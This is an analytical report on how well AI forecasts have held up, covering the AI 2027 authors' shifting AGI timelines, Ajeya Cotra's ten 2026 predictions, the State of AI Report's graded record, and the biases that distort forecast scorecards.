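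The tracker is more useful for showing that predictions about security and government came true early, while those about capabilities came true late. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's fictional model was due to have similar hacking skills. If that pattern is real, someone who watches only benchmark scores will notice some risks too late.

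### How the authors changed their dates

The authors have published many dates of their own, separate from the scenario's. The table gives their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first four rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last is calculated from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

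| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and only three years apart in April 2025, mostly because Lifland moved his earlier. He did so partly because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. During 2025 both moved their forecasts later, Lifland partly because of corrections to the group's model and METR's trial with programmers. In April 2026 both moved them earlier again, after METR's new task suite showed faster growth and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them.

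The *Guardian* and other newspapers made the delay look larger than it was by comparing the old modal year, 2027, with the newer and later medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of two to three years.

In August, the group used three methods to estimate when an AI could replace a company's programmers. One was based on time horizons, another on how much AI speeds up coding, and the third on revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen assumptions that confirmed its existing views.

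Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. They expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, depending on the author.

METR's figures for Anthropic are a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress, with 80% of the increase due to AI. This implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which Lifland and colleagues put five months ahead of the scenario. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, AI has to make algorithmic progress 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

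Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' 2.3% for a gold medal in mathematics. But if the total speed-up was 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be about 1.2, and the model would not have been badly wrong. These forecasts have changed a lot because of a single uncertain estimate from one company.

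Revising a forecast in both directions is usually a good sign, since a forecaster who can foresee the next revision should make it now. But it gives supporters and critics many dates to choose from. If AGI arrives in 2028, people can quote Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast as exactly right or his January 2026 forecast as almost three years too late. To avoid this, a scorer has to count every dated forecast separately.

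### Cotra's ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also made the 24-hour time-horizon forecast, used her blog Planned Obsolescence to publish ten predictions that are unusually easy to score. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. The table shows her 13 August assessment of the predictions, from Planned Obsolescence (2026).

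| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible this year |
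| Game design | Make a decent two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, a bit ahead in the two kinds of game task, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, AI seemed to be reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

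A rough count supports her view. Her probabilities imply five completed tasks by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they are completed at an even pace. On a generous reading, AI had done four, a third more than expected. But with so few tasks, a change of one would have put AI either exactly on schedule or two thirds ahead.

The mathematics paper is the most doubtful of the four. When Cotra first announced that this prediction had proved wrong, several people replied that AI could find the proof but could not explain it well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, though she had worded the prediction in terms of a paper.

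Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their scores sometimes differed. Claude Fable rated it likely that AI had organised an undocumented birthday party somewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and Cotra agreed with Sol's rating. Fable also initially scored the four-minute film as achieved, but the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

If the August results still held at the end of the year, her average Brier score would be 0.22, only a little better than always saying 50%. One more success among the easier tasks would bring it to 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect with these probabilities. She notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

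Cotra's errors in 2025 went in the opposite direction. She overestimated almost every benchmark score except FrontierMath, but her forecast of $17 billion in revenue for the AI companies was far too low, as was the median forecast in the AI Digest survey. Her 2026 list also includes a 10% chance of almost fully automated AI research by the end of the year and a 0.5% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. If neither happens, she will score well on both, but so will anyone who dismissed the possibilities.

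### Forecasts that were too slow

Predictions of slow progress can also miss by a wide margin, though they attract less mockery when they do. According to the blogger Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2. The top of Greenblatt's range just reaches the bottom of METR's plausible range, so his forecast was probably too low. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either.

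Cotra's long-term forecast from 2020 estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI by comparison with the brain and with evolution. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the true figure was around 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% multiplies it by 243, so an error in one growth rate can outweigh careful work on the rest of a model.

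The Pennsylvania forecast of a plateau in METR's time horizons belongs here too. It differs from the older forecasts on Boys Who Cried AI probably because the field changed, rather than because a different kind of person made them. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs that worked on narrow problems, and no measured trend connected those problems to general intelligence. Forecasters in the 2020s had benchmark scores that rose year after year, and many still assumed that the rise would slow.

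### The State of AI Report

A long record of predictions is better evidence of forecasting skill than a single prediction. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes up to ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. By 2026 it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

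This rate may be better than chance, because many of the predictions were about events that rarely happen in a given year, such as a particular takeover failing. Getting half of those right would take skill. Correctly predicting likely events would deserve much less credit. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell which of these descriptions fits better.

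The State of AI Report found that most of its missed predictions had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model was also too early. It was too pessimistic when it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would tail off.

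They scored 75% on ten predictions about companies' products and behaviour, and 38% on each of two other topics, investment and geopolitics, with four predictions apiece. With so few predictions, the difference could be luck. Their latest year was among their weakest, at 45%, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. More than half of that score comes from partial hits, which depend most on the graders' judgment.

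### What distorts a scorecard

Boys Who Cried AI has closed 20 predictions and marked every one as wrong, which shows only that its author looked for failures. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) has the opposite bias, though it links to the full record. The first success it lists, about local opposition to data centres swaying elections, had received only a partial grade because the elections had not yet taken place. Selection can also make luck look like skill. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 11 will get at least nine right, and journalists will later interview those 11.

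Vague wording lets a scorer choose the outcome. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". Boys Who Cried AI set a deadline of 2021 for this and marked it wrong. It also set a deadline for Altman's 2023 remark that jobs would definitely go away, though the remark contains no date. A strict scorer would leave both out, even though Altman has since conceded that he had expected a faster effect.

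One of the open predictions in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents. The wording is precise enough that anyone will be able to look up whether it came true. Another is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model. This one sounds just as exact, but the result will depend on which agent and tasks the graders pick.

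Deadlines can move in less obvious ways than Musk's. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but if companies or governments slow AI down and the predicted systems arrive late, the project can say that its condition was not met. A fair scorer would then have to leave the forecast unscored, even if the systems would have been late without the slowdown.

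Some scorers also decide too early. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) calls revenue his clearest miss, because he predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A reader pointed out that it was not yet April, so the deadline had not passed. A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had been, would close that gap in under three months. A later review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), instead calls his prediction that open-source models would fade the clearest miss. It grades three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

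Commercial interest affects which predictions people make and who can check them. Musk and Amodei run companies that raise money from investors, and predictions of rapid progress help them raise it. Benaich invests in AI companies. Other interests can have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and early dates make that more urgent. These interests are a good reason not to let forecasters alone decide whether they were right, though they don't make a forecast wrong. For example, outsiders could not check Amodei's statement that AI wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic.

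Anthropic also predicted AI about as capable as a Nobel Prize winner by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt credits the company for making a prediction at all, defines more precisely what would count, and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He will score 0.88 if such AI arrives in time by his definition and 0.004 if it doesn't.
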